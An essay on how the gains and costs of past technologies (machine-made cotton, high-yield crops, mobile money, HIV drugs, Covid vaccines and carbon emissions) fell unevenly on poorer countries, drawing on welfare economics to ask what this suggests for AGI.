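# How poorer countries have borne the costs of new technologies, and what this suggests about AGI

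## How a technology's gains and costs can fall on different countries

Steam power, electricity and the internet raised incomes first, and usually most, in the countries that built them. Some of the costs of new technologies have fallen on other countries, often poorer ones, which had little say in how the technology was made or used and few ways to claim compensation afterwards. Climate change is the largest case, and social media and the low-paid work behind artificial intelligence (AI) are more recent ones. AI may change production as much as steam did, which raises the question of whether its gains and costs will be split between countries in the same way. In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) object that writers on advanced AI often treat its social impact as the same for every population.

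### Technologies, countries and the state of AI

A transformative technology is one that changes production and daily life across most of an economy. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) borrows three marks of such technologies from the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg. People can adapt them to many tasks, they keep improving for a long time, and they prompt further inventions that make the original more valuable. The electric motor had all three. The further inventions matter a good deal for how the gains are distributed between countries, because a motor is worth less to a factory owner who lacks a reliable grid, trained mechanics and a building laid out for the new machines.

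Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues use a very similar idea in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), but they also expect such systems to pursue long-term goals with little or no human intervention. In December 2024, they expected these systems to arrive in five to ten years.

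By December 2026 AI has moved a long way towards that description. The evaluator METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), found that the best public models succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure on its largely software tasks was about one hour. AI has also proved famous open conjectures in mathematics and computer science, but its reliability lags behind. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues gave models questions that people find easy. The five best models averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, and most of the errors were in visual perception. By the definition above, AGI looks close in software and mathematics and further off in work that depends on seeing accurately. American companies make the strongest public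 models, and the best freely downloadable ones are Chinese and some months behind. More than a billion people use AI, while Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite a figure of two billion who have no internet access.

"Developing countries" means low- and middle-income countries in the World Bank's classification. Each July the Bank sorts 218 economies by gross national income per person, which is the total income of a country's residents divided by their number (World Bank, *Who moves up and why?*, 2026). The category is rough, and some of the Bank's own economists would like to drop the term. In *Time to stop referring to the "developing world"*, they count 135 such countries with 6.7 billion people, 84% of humanity, and point out that these countries have very little in common. "Global South" is also a rough category. It usually includes Chile and Uruguay, although both are high-income, and Abungu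 and colleagues exclude China from it.

China is the hardest case for the category of developing countries. Its income per person was $14,230 in the latest update, according to an Our World in Data text that Human Progress republished, so it still counts as developing because it is $145 below the high-income line of $14,375. People's Daily's *Nation's CO2 emissions set to decline as clean energy lead grows* (2026), citing the annual Global Carbon Budget, reports that China also produces 32% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a world total of 38.2 billion tonnes for the year, so China's share is about 12 billion tonnes. If China crosses the line next July, the group will lose nearly a third of the world's emissions and one of the two leading AI builders, even though the emissions and the data centres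 will not have changed. Smaller countries have changed income group because of statistical revisions. Togo left the low-income group in 2026 mainly because a census cut the estimate of its population by 11.7%, and Jordan moved up after its statisticians found the economy to be nearly 10% larger than they had thought. Any total for developing countries should therefore show China separately where including it changes the result.

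Saying that "Country B lost" can mislead, because a national average doesn't show who inside the country gains. Many of the world's poorest people live in middle-income countries, as Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?* notes. Sen (2000), in *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, gives an example from within one country, India's Narmada Dam, which was meant to bring water to a great many people but would flood the homes of many others, who were offered compensation widely seen as inadequate. Similarly, the owner of a firm in a poor country may profit from a foreign contract while the firm's employees bear its risks, and a government may welcome a technology that helps it watch its critics.

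### Four routes to uneven harm

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction that caused it. *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (Hicks, 1939) describes people as affecting one another "in ways for which we do not pay, or are not paid". Within one country, a government can tax the harmful activity and a court can award damages. When an externality crosses a border, the people it harms have no vote in the country where the decision is made, and they seldom have access to a court that can bind those responsible. For example, carbon dioxide from coal that British factories burned a century ago still adds to the heat in Pakistan.

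Neglecting safeguards in a small market is different because many of the people at risk are the company's own customers. Hiring staff who read a language and learning which of its words are threats is largely a fixed cost, while the advertising revenue from that language may be tiny. A manager comparing the two will protect the large markets first and may never get to the small ones. Facebook, for example, had too few Burmese-speaking reviewers in Myanmar. The company saves money and other people bear the harm, including people who never used the app.

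Weak bargaining power can produce a lopsided result even when everyone has signed a contract. A worker with no better offer accepts low pay and unpleasant conditions, and a government short of investment accepts a deal that leaves it little tax revenue. Kenyans, for example, labelled data for American AI companies at low wages. Harm is harder to establish in such cases than with an externality, because the job may still have been the best one available. The dispute is usually about the size of the worker's share and about risks the employer did not explain. Having something that others need does not guarantee bargaining power. Tech Policy Press' *The 'AI for Good' Agenda* lists Africa among the largest suppliers of critical minerals as well as a source of cheap labour for AI training. How much leverage this gives presumably depends on how many others sell the same thing and whether the sellers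 act together. Abungu and colleagues argue that limited bargaining power has already made many poorer countries reliant on richer ones, and that further economic decline would deepen this dependence.

Finally, a useful technology may arrive late or cost too much, as HIV medicines did in much of Africa. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give an older example. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mother and child in a difficult birth. The family kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Doctors adopted it widely only after the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device in 1723. Volvo, by contrast, filed an open patent on the three-point seat belt in 1959, letting other manufacturers use the design without paying royalties.

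Whether delay counts as a cost depends on the baseline. A woman who died in labour in 1680 was no worse off than if forceps had never been invented, so in the ordinary sense of "cost" the Chamberlens imposed none on her. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would answer that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and on that view withholding it is a wrong in itself. Someone who rejects the claim will count late arrival only as a smaller gain. Both sides can accept, however, that delay imposes a cost when a country without the new machine has to compete with countries that have it and the price of its exports falls, because it is then poorer than before.

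### Could compensate, and does compensate

Suppose a technology makes country A 100 richer and country B 30 poorer, measured in the same currency. The world as a whole is 70 richer. Is this an improvement, even though B is worse off?

In the 1930s a school of economists led by Lionel Robbins held that economists could not judge whether a change that helps some people and hurts others is an improvement, because they cannot weigh one person's gain against another's loss. They could safely endorse only a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Almost no real policy meets that standard, as *Pareto's Revenge* (Kanbur, 2005) observes. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed an alternative, now called the Kaldor-Hicks test. A change passes if the gainers could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. Kaldor's example was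 the 1846 repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, a change that made bread cheaper but hurt landowners. Kaldor considered it "a political question" whether the landowners should actually receive any compensation, according to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Allan Feldman's entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law.

With the numbers above, A could pay B 30 and keep 70, so the technology passes. It passes whether or not A pays anything:

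| A pays B | A's result | B's result | World total | Passes Kaldor-Hicks | Pareto improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100 | −30 | +70 | yes | no |
| 30 | +70 | 0 | +70 | yes | yes |
| 50 | +50 | +20 | +70 | yes | yes |

Sen calls such tests "either redundant or unconvincing". The test adds nothing if A has paid, because we can already see from the outcome that nobody lost. If A has not paid, B is still worse off, whether or not A could have paid.

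Calling the technology an improvement when A doesn't compensate B means counting a dollar in A and a dollar in B as equal. Kanbur sets out a common alternative, in which social welfare is the sum of the logarithms of people's incomes. A small change in someone's income then counts in proportion to one divided by that income. Suppose everyone in A has an income of 50,000 and everyone in B has 5,000. A's gain is worth 100/50,000, or 0.002, and B's loss is worth 30/5,000, or 0.006, so the technology lowers welfare although it raises the world's income. The loss outweighs the gain once people in A are more than about three and a third times (100/30) as rich as people in B. Other weights would change that threshold, and there is no neutral way to choose them, which is why Hicks wanted to avoid weights altogether.

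Kanbur also raises an objection that no choice of weights removes. Take two equally poor people, and a reform that gives one of them 100 and takes 30 from the other. Suppose a redesign would instead give each of them 30. The total gain would fall from 70 to 60, but Kanbur would still choose the redesign rather than let one poor person's gain cancel another's loss. One objection is that hardly any reform would pass such a rule. Kanbur's answer is to combine reforms with compensation or, better, to have a standing system of taxes and transfers that lets nobody fall below a minimum. Governments could then judge each change by its total gain alone. Some countries have something like this system, but there is no global equivalent, and foreign aid is a weak substitute because donors can cut it when they please. This seems to deserve more attention than it gets, because an argument from total gains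 that is tolerable when winners and losers share one treasury is much weaker for A and B.

One defence of leaving losers uncompensated is that gains and losses even out over many changes, so that nearly everyone is ahead in the end. DeMartino examines this reasoning in *Harming Irreparably* and finds it deficient, noting that the harm from economic liberalisation often fell on the most vulnerable. The defence works only if the losses fall on different parties each time. If B loses 30 from steam, 30 from the next technology and 30 from the one after, nothing evens out. Whether poorer countries have been in that position is a question for the historical record. Hicks offered another defence in a footnote, arguing that people ought to allow for the risk of ordinary changes such as inventions, and that in those cases this was "probably a decisive consideration" against compensation. This has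 some force for a mill owner who failed to watch a competitor, but much less for a farmer whose rains fail because of engines on another continent. Hicks himself wrote that progress without compensation had "accumulated a roll of victims".

Even the figure of 70 is less reliable than it looks. Feldman's entry explains that when a change alters relative prices, the Kaldor-Hicks test can approve both the change and its reversal, a flaw that the economist Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. Transformative technologies alter relative prices a great deal, so the calculation is least reliable in the cases of most interest. Deaths are a separate difficulty. Economists usually put a monetary value, in advance, on a small risk of death spread over many people, and treat that risk as the loss to be compensated. *Regulation, Compensation, and the Loss of Life* rejects this step and argues that the test is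 much harder to pass than economists suppose when a policy can reasonably be expected to kill someone. If B's loss of 30 includes deaths, a transfer of 30 to B's treasury does not compensate the people who died.

For each technology, we therefore need to ask who gained, who lost, who could refuse and who was compensated. The first two questions apply to people as well as countries, and their answers depend on what would have happened without the technology. Refusal matters because, as Kanbur points out, losers within a country resist, and their resistance can win them better terms. People in B can rarely block a decision made in A, and a worker whose only alternative is unemployment has little real ability to refuse. A promise of compensation, or a fund with no money in it, leaves B at minus 30, and a payment to B's government may never reach the people who bore the loss.

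## From steam power to mobile phones: what reached poorer countries

### Machine-made cotton

In 1700 India was the world's main producer of cotton textiles, and Indian cloth sold from the Red Sea to London. By 1880 British mills supplied more than half of the cotton goods used in India. The reversal came from spinning and weaving machines, powered first by hand and later by water and steam.

Indian producers had competed on skill and low wages. According to *Cotton Textiles and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Gupta, 2005), a weaver in Lancashire, the centre of the English industry, earned about nine shillings a week around 1770, six times as much as an Indian weaver. British manufacturers could not afford to use Indian methods at British wages, so they had a strong reason to look for labour-saving machines. A woman spinning by hand in India needed about 10,000 hours to spin 100 pounds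 of yarn. In 1780 a worker using the newest machine, Crompton's mule, needed about 2,000 hours to spin the same weight of finer yarn, and by 1825 this had fallen to 135 hours. Weaving changed later, because there was no commercially successful power loom until 1822. After allowing for inflation, the English price of coarse yarn fell by about three quarters between the early 1780s and the early 1820s, and the price of calico, a plain cotton cloth, fell by 71%.

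Whether low wages make a product cheap depends on how much each worker produces. In 1770 British wages were 6 times Indian wages, but British productivity was only about 2.5 times as high, so the labour to make the same amount of cloth cost 2.4 times as much in Britain as in India (6/2.5). By 1820 British wages were 5.17 times Indian wages and productivity was 16.25 times as high, so British labour cost only 0.32 times as much. Expensive raw cotton delayed the effect on prices until after the Napoleonic Wars, when American plantations, worked by enslaved people, expanded supply.

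Indian cloth lost market share first in Britain, then in markets such as West Africa, and last in India, where freight costs still protected local producers. Exports to Britain fell from about 2.2 million pieces a year in the 1790s to 271,000 in the 1830s, while total exports fell less steeply, from 4.5 million to 3 million. Inside India, British goods had about 4% of the market in the early 1830s, 35% in the late 1850s and 58% in 1880–81. These shares are based on the assumption that each Indian used two and a half pounds of cotton a year throughout. If people bought more cloth as it got cheaper, the later shares are too high. A chart in slides by Hai (2022), based on the historian Tirthankar Roy's figures, also shows a decline, with handloom output in South Asia roughly halving between the 1790s and the early twentieth century, from about 1,270 million square yards to about 650 million.

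Employment is harder to establish, since India had no national census until the 1870s. *Indian deindustrialization revisited* (Nagar 2026) estimates it by combining plausible values for output per worker with the total amount of material used. In a crude version of that calculation, a woman spinning full-time could clean and spin about 30 pounds of cotton a year. Indians were using some 160 million pounds of British cotton goods a year in the late 1850s, and spinning that much by hand would have taken more than five million women working full-time. Fewer full-time jobs than that disappeared, because Indians would have bought less cloth at the old prices, but many women spun part-time, so the number who lost some income could be higher. In the best-known regional estimate, Amiya Bagchi's for Gangetic Bihar, the share of people living from industry fell from about a fifth in the 1810s to less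 than a tenth in 1901, and most of the fall was in spinning.

Weavers did better at first. Yarn was their main expense (the yarn for two pieces of cloth cost twice as much as a loom), and cheap imports lowered it. They suffered later, when machine-made cloth arrived, and many went back to farming. Indian cloth buyers gained throughout. Ideas for India's *Falling behind* (2018) argues that the textile decline had little effect on average living standards, because industrial exports were less than 5% of India's output even at their peak, and that stagnant farming did far more damage. This is probably right about the average, but widows who had lived by spinning lost their livelihood, and neither the cloth buyers nor the mill owners compensated them.

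### Why India lost its markets

Broadberry and Gupta see British productivity as the main cause of India's deindustrialization. Clingingsmith and Williamson (2008), in *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India*, also look for causes inside India. They argue that the break-up of the Mughal Empire and more frequent droughts hurt harvests and raised the price of grain. Textile workers then needed higher money wages to eat, which made Indian cloth more expensive before British machines had much effect. The historian Prasannan Parthasarathi blames policy, arguing that Britain protected its own young industry, and that the colonial government later taxed Indian producers heavily and did little to help them adopt new methods.

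We can roughly test the first two accounts with the figures for 1770 and 1820. If only wages had changed, Britain's labour cost relative to India's would have fallen from 2.4 to 2.1 and India would have kept its advantage, whereas the change in productivity alone would have cut it to 0.37. Indian weavers' earnings did rise by a third between 1770 and 1790, consistent with the grain-price account, but Lancashire earnings rose by nearly half. Expensive grain may well have hurt Indian exporters, but it can't explain why they lost to Britain in particular.

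The test relies on weak data. Broadberry and Gupta infer the British productivity gain mostly from falling prices, assume that Indian productivity stood still, and piece together Indian wages from different regions. But their conclusion would hold even if the British productivity advantage in 1820 were half their estimate, because British labour would still have been a third cheaper. The timing of the Indian decline also matters, because an early decline would point to trouble within India and a late one to machines. Ray (2009), in *Identifying the woes of the cotton textile industry in Bengal*, disputes the usual dating for Bengal.

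Policy is harder to rule out as a cause. Parliament banned imports of printed Indian calicoes in 1701 and extended the ban in 1721 to plain white cottons unless merchants re-exported them. The restrictions lasted until 1774. Broadberry and Gupta doubt that the bans mattered much for cotton, because wool and linen producers had pressed for them more than the few cotton makers had, British imports from India kept growing, and a ban at home could not help a British firm sell in Africa. Other historians think the bans gave British producers a home market in which to learn. A productivity calculation can't settle this, because protection may be one reason the productivity gains happened in Lancashire.

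Colonial rule mattered more clearly after 1800. The cotton industries of France, Russia and the Americas grew behind tariffs, but India's British rulers did not give India that option. Tariffs would have raised cloth prices for Indian buyers and might have protected inefficient firms. Even without tariffs, Indian merchants built cotton mills from the 1860s, and by the early twentieth century cotton was the country's second-largest industry. Machines seem to explain most of the lost exports, while colonial rule explains why Indians could not choose to slow the loss of sales at home.

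### How late a technology arrives and how much people use it

India had steam engines early in the nineteenth century, but relatively few of them. Knowing when a technology reached a country is therefore little help in judging how much it changed that country. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separately measure when each of 25 technologies arrived and how widely it was used, across 139 countries.

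Comin and Mestieri start from a curve showing how much of a technology a country uses over time, such as its number of telephone lines, after allowing for the size of its economy. These curves have a similar shape everywhere, steep at first and then flatter. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. A country whose curve lies 40 years to the right of another's adopted the technology 40 years later. If its curve is lower, even in the long run, it uses the technology less intensively. Where records begin too late to show when a technology arrived, they estimate the date from how quickly the curve is flattening, since a recent adopter's curve is still bending more sharply.

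Comin and Mestieri estimate that a technology reaches a country 42 years after its invention on average, and that the average country uses it 47% as intensively as a group of 17 countries they call Western, although the group includes Japan. Their fitted trends imply that a technology invented in 1820 reached Western countries after about 37 years and the others after about 79. For one invented in 1980, the lags are about 11 and 14 years. While the gap in arrival times narrowed, the gap in intensity of use widened. Outside the Western group, intensity falls from about 55% of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 to about 25% for one invented in 1980.

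| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years | Average intensity (Western = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

The averages in the table give some reason for caution about the second trend. The large drop comes between the early technologies and those of the late nineteenth century, and mobile phones and the internet have higher averages than cars. Comin and Mestieri also consider a single break around 1860, but find that a steady decline fits somewhat better. The averages cover every country with usable estimates, which means only 23 countries for spindles but 71 for mobile phones. The countries that kept early records may also be the ones that used the machines most.

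Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri estimate that differences in how technologies spread account for about three quarters of that widening, with late arrival mattering most in the nineteenth century and low intensity of use in the twentieth. They don't try to explain why intensity is low. It could reflect bad roads, scarce credit, taxes on equipment or powerful firms that block competitors. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) also finds that technologies have arrived faster over time. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. The report recommends adapting new tools to local conditions rather than just importing them.

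### High-yield crops

The Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops from the 1960s, began with that kind of adaptation. Heavy doses of fertiliser made traditional wheat and rice grow tall and topple over. Breeders in Mexico and the Philippines produced shorter plants with stiff stems that could carry more grain. Foundations and governments paid for most of the work, and the breeders shared their seed freely with national research programmes, which crossed it with local varieties. Farmers could also save grain from one harvest to plant the next.

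Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated in *Science* in 2003 that without this research, crop yields in developing countries would have been about a fifth lower in 2000, and food prices 35% to 66% higher. Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Wingender later estimated that a ten-year delay would have cut developing countries' income per person in 2010 by 17%. Both results come from models of a world without the new seeds, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the benefit was clearly very large.

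Africa gained later and less than Asia and Latin America. The first varieties were wheat and rice for irrigated land, whereas many African farmers grew cassava, sorghum or millet on rain-fed land. Breeders had little to offer them until the 1980s, and free seed was not enough where nobody had yet bred a plant for the local soil and rainfall. Some farmers ended up worse off because grain prices fell while their own yields did not rise. In parts of India, notably Punjab, the new methods also depleted groundwater.

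### Mobile phones and mobile money

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat phones in low-income countries as evidence that technology can sometimes help people with fewer complications than foreign aid. A well-known example comes from the coast of Kerala in southern India, where phone companies extended coverage one area at a time between 1997 and 2001. This let the economist Robert Jensen compare fish markets with and without phones. Before coverage arrived, fishermen threw away 5% to 8% of their catch because they had landed it where there were too few buyers. Once they could call ahead, the waste almost disappeared. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8%, and the price of fish fell by about 4%.

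The Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched the payment service M-Pesa in 2007. Customers give cash to a shopkeeper, who credits their phone account. They can then send the money by text message to someone who withdraws it at another shop. Tavneet Suri and William Jack compared households in areas where the number of these shopkeepers grew quickly with households elsewhere. They estimated in 2016 that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, about 2% of the country's total, out of extreme poverty. One reason seems to be that relatives could send help quickly after an illness or a bad harvest. The areas that gained shopkeepers quickly may have differed in other ways, though Suri and Jack found no sign that they had been growing richer beforehand.

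Phones spread quickly because a single mast could serve a district that had never had landlines, handsets became cheap, and customers could buy a few minutes of calls at a time. The mobile money service M-Pesa worked on the most basic phones. Its designers had planned a tool for repaying small loans, but changed it when customers in the trial used it to send money to each other. The Central Bank of Kenya let Safaricom run the service without a banking licence. Unlike medicines that cost more than a patient's yearly income, phone services could earn private companies a profit from poor customers.

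### HIV drugs

In 1996 doctors showed that a combination of drugs could turn HIV from a fatal infection into a manageable one. Treatment cost more than $10,000 a year per person, and most of the people who needed it lived in Africa. At the end of 2003, about 100,000 of the more than 20 million people with HIV in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving it.

The price of HIV drugs had little to do with the cost of making them. Until 2005, India granted patents on ways of making medicines but not on the medicines themselves, so its manufacturers could legally copy the drugs by other methods. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination of them for $350 a year per patient. Two months later, after worldwide protests, 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against a South African law that made cheaper medicines easier to obtain. Competition between manufacturers and, later, licences from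 patent holders pushed the price down further. By 2023 the Global Fund, which finances health programmes internationally, was paying less than $45 a year per patient for a better treatment.

Most patients could not afford even $350. The Global Fund, which began work in 2002, and the American programme PEPFAR, which began in 2003, paid for drugs, clinics and staff. By the end of 2024, 31.6 million people worldwide were on treatment, according to the United Nations programme UNAIDS, and yearly AIDS deaths had fallen from about 2.1 million in 2004 to 630,000. Without public money, the cheaper drugs would have reached far fewer people, and at the original prices the same money would have treated only a small fraction as many.

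Access to treatment also depended on governments in the affected countries. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and his government was slow to offer treatment. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated that this delay led to more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005. Relying on donors is also risky. Some clinics closed in early 2025 when the United States froze most foreign aid.

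### Covid-19 vaccines

Covid-19 vaccines reached poorer countries much faster than HIV drugs had, but a delay of months still led to many deaths. By the end of 2021, about three quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths worldwide in their first year of use. They calculated that vaccinating 20% of people in low-income countries by the end of 2021 would have prevented 45% more deaths there than the vaccines actually did. This figure is uncertain because it relies on estimates of deaths in countries that register few of them.

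The main problem for poorer countries in 2021 was the scarcity of Covid vaccines, not their price. Rich governments had paid for research and factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and in return their orders, often for several doses per person, were filled first. COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines, raised its money later. It planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion. Much of its early supply was due to come from the Serum Institute of India, but India stopped most exports that spring when its own epidemic surged.

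India and South Africa proposed in October 2020 that members of the World Trade Organization suspend patents and related rights on Covid-19 products. The members agreed only to a narrower measure in June 2022, when doses were no longer scarce. It is unclear how much an earlier waiver would have helped. Moderna had promised in October 2020 not to enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic, yet no other company mass-produced a copy of its vaccine. Making one required equipment, trained staff and unpublished know-how that Moderna did not share. Scientists at Afrigen in Cape Town worked out their own version from public information, but by early 2022 had made only laboratory quantities. Indian companies had been able to copy HIV pills because they already had the chemists and factories. Most poorer countries had neither the trained staff nor the factories for the newest vaccines, and by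 2021 it was too late to develop them for that pandemic.

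## Climate damage: who emitted and who lost

### Who emitted

Some of the carbon dioxide from Britain's steam-powered cotton mills is still in the air, so a country's contribution to warming depends more on its total emissions over time than on its emissions this year. The approximate shares below come from the Global Carbon Project's data on carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement.

| | Share of world population | Share of emissions, 1750–2024 | Tonnes per person in 2024 |
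|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 24% | 14 |
| European Union | 6% | 16% | 5.5 |
| China | 17% | 15% | 8.7 |
| India | 18% | 4% | 2.2 |
| Africa | 19% | 3% | 1 |
| World | 100% | 100% | 4.7 |

The United States has emitted about 1,270 tonnes since 1750 for each of its current residents, and India about 45. The average person in the World Bank's low-income countries emits roughly 0.3 tonnes a year. China's position has changed fastest. Its emissions per person passed the world average around 2005 and are now nearly twice that average, and its cumulative total has probably caught up with the European Union's since 2024. These figures assign emissions to the country where the fuel is burned, so steel made in China for an American bridge counts as Chinese. They also leave out deforestation, and including it would raise the shares of Brazil and Indonesia.

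Differences between people are larger still. *Two-thirds of global warming since 1990 caused by world's 'wealthiest 10%'* (Tandon, 2025) reports an estimate that the richest tenth of the world's people caused 65% of the 0.61°C of warming between 1990 and 2020. That tenth includes well-off people in China, India and Brazil.

### Why hot countries lose more

Most tropical countries have warmed less than countries further north, yet warming seems to have harmed them more. The main reason is that they were already hot. Crops and workers do best within a range of temperatures, so an extra degree can help a cold country and hurt a hot one.

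In 2015 Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel estimated how temperature affects economic growth by comparing each country's growth in its hotter and cooler years. They fitted a curve shaped like an upside-down U. If T is a country's average temperature in degrees Celsius, one extra degree changes that year's growth by about 1.27 − 0.097T percentage points. The effect is zero at about 13°C, close to the average temperature where most Americans live. An extra degree raises growth by 0.8 points at 5°C and lowers it by 1.2 points at 25°C, roughly India's average. Nana, Bothe and Chancel (2026), in *Climate Shocks and the Distribution of Income and Wealth*, found a similar shape using daily temperatures from 159 countries. Days with moderate temperatures made almost no difference to income growth, while days above 30°C clearly reduced it.

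Poorer countries also have a larger share of people working in the heat. Farming employs more than 40% of India's workers and less than 2% of America's. Heat cost India 4.2% of its GDP in 2025, compared with 0.91% worldwide, according to Hindustan Times' *How climate crisis is hurting India more than the world* (2026), which draws on that year's Lancet Countdown, an annual review of climate and health.

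The other difference is that rich countries have more money to adapt. Most American homes have air conditioning, compared with about one in ten Indian homes. But it is unclear how much this money has protected them so far. *Heat, Informality, and Misallocation* (Rexer and Sharma, 2026) found that a year one degree hotter shrank firms by 11.6%, mostly large ones, and pushed workers into small informal businesses. Over several decades the large firms adapted, which offset nearly 60% of the initial fall in their demand for labour. But the relationship between temperature and national growth has hardly changed since the 1960s, although the world has become much richer. If income were the main defence, temperature should affect growth less now than it did then.

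### From one country's emissions to another's income

An attribution study estimates how much of a harm a given emitter, or warming as a whole, caused. Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying climate loss and damage consistent with a social cost of carbon*, published the most detailed attempt to do this for countries' incomes. To find what American emissions since 1990 cost India, they worked through four steps:

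1. They ran a simple climate model twice, once with the world's actual emissions and once without American emissions after 1990. The difference between the runs is the global warming that those emissions caused.
2. They converted global warming into Indian warming. Thirty detailed climate models show how much each part of the world warms for every degree of global warming, and the researchers averaged the results for India according to where people live.
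3. They used an updated version of the 2015 curve to estimate how much faster India would have grown each year without that extra heat.
4. They built two paths of Indian income from 1990 onwards, one with actual growth and one with the faster growth, and added up the yearly gaps.

Small changes in growth add up over time. An economy that starts at 100 reaches 432 after 30 years if it grows 5% a year, and 420 if it grows 4.9%. That gap of 12 is the loss in the last year, and the total loss also includes the smaller gaps in the 29 years before it.

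Burke and his co-authors then add interest to past losses. At 2% a year, $100 lost in 1990 counts as $181 in 2020. They reason that the harmed country could have invested the money, and that without interest an emitter would gain by delaying payment. They discount future losses at the same rate, so $100 lost in 2100 counts as about $21 in 2020. A higher rate therefore increases the value of past damage and reduces the value of future damage.

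Earlier researchers had done parts of this calculation. In 2019 Noah Diffenbaugh and Burke removed all human-caused warming from the record, not just one country's share. They estimated that warming had made India's income per person in 2010 31% lower and Norway's 34% higher. They also estimated that it had made the output gap between the richest and poorest countries 25% larger, a figure repeated in Stanford University's *Study links past emissions to trillions in future economic damages*. Callahan and Mankin (2022), in *Globally unequal effect of extreme heat on economic growth*, studied heat waves instead of average temperatures and found the greatest losses in poor tropical regions. Country-by-country estimates from the same year attributed at least $1.8 trillion of losses between 1990 and 2014 to emissions from the United States and a similar amount to China's. They also attributed gains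 of about the same size to each country's emissions, mostly in cold, rich places.

### What American and Chinese emissions cost

American emissions since 1990 had caused about $10 trillion of damage worldwide by 2020, according to Burke and colleagues. About $500 billion of it fell on India (uncertainty range $180 billion to $1.3 trillion) and $330 billion on Brazil ($110 billion to $820 billion). Nearly $3 trillion fell on the United States itself and $1.4 trillion on Europe, according to Stanford University. Rich countries therefore bore a large part of the damage in dollars, but India lost more than the United States relative to the size of its economy. India's loss equals about 19% of its 2020 output, compared with about 14% for the United States.

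Burke and his co-authors also calculate damage per tonne. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 1990 had caused $180 of damage worldwide by 2020 ($40 to $530) and will cause a further $1,840 by 2100 ($500 to $5,700). The average American was responsible for about 20 tonnes in 1990, which had done $3,600 of damage by 2020 ($800 to $10,600) and will do another $36,800 by 2100 ($10,000 to $114,000). The average Indian's 0.7 tonnes that year had done about $126 of damage by 2020. Most of the harm from past emissions is therefore still to come, even if the emitter stops now. Removing carbon dioxide from the air helps less the longer it has been there, since half of the expected damage has happened after 25 years.

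Tonnes emitted later had less time to do damage before 2020, so multiplying $180 by all the tonnes emitted since 1990 would overstate the total. The United States emitted roughly 173 billion tonnes from fossil fuels between 1990 and 2020, which at $180 each would come to $31 trillion, three times the estimated total.

The same timing affects China's share. BBC Science Focus' *The US is now paying more than any other country* gives the totals from the 2026 study, and dividing them by population in 2020 gives a very different picture:

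| Emitter | Damage caused worldwide, 1990–2020 | Damage caused per resident |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $10.2 trillion | about $31,000 |
| China | $8.7 trillion | about $6,200 |
| European Union | $6.4 trillion | about $14,000 |
| United Kingdom | $1.1 trillion | about $16,000 |

China burned more fossil fuel than the United States over those 30 years, emitting about 197 billion tonnes, but mostly after 2005. As those emissions keep warming the planet, the total damage they cause is likely to exceed that caused by America's emissions. The claim that rich countries caused the damage and developing countries suffered it therefore needs an exception for China, at least when comparing total damage rather than damage per person.

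BBC Science Focus reports that the United States itself lost $16.2 trillion from global emissions, more than the damage it caused. The loss is so big mostly because the US economy is so large, and it doesn't compensate others for the harm Americans did to them.

### Slower growth or a temporary loss

These estimates depend heavily on whether an economy recovers the output it loses in a hot year. If an economy with an output of 100 normally grows 3% a year and heat cuts growth to 2% for one year, output reaches 102 instead of 103. If heat affects only the level of income, the economy catches up the following year and reaches 106.1, as it would have anyway. If the damage lasts, the economy grows 3% from 102 and stays permanently about 1% smaller than it would have been.

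If every year were that hot, a level effect would keep output 1% below its old path. A growth effect would push output another 1% behind each year, leaving the economy a quarter smaller after 30 years than it would have been.

To tell the two apart, Burke and colleagues add up a hot year's effects on growth in that year and the years after it. A total near zero means the economy caught up. In the 2015 data, the total was negative but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. With data up to 2019, it is clearly negative for countries averaging more than about 15°C. A second method shows that output in these countries is still lower 15 years after the heat, although the uncertainty grows with time. In cold countries, a hot year first raises output, and any later loss is too small to be sure of.

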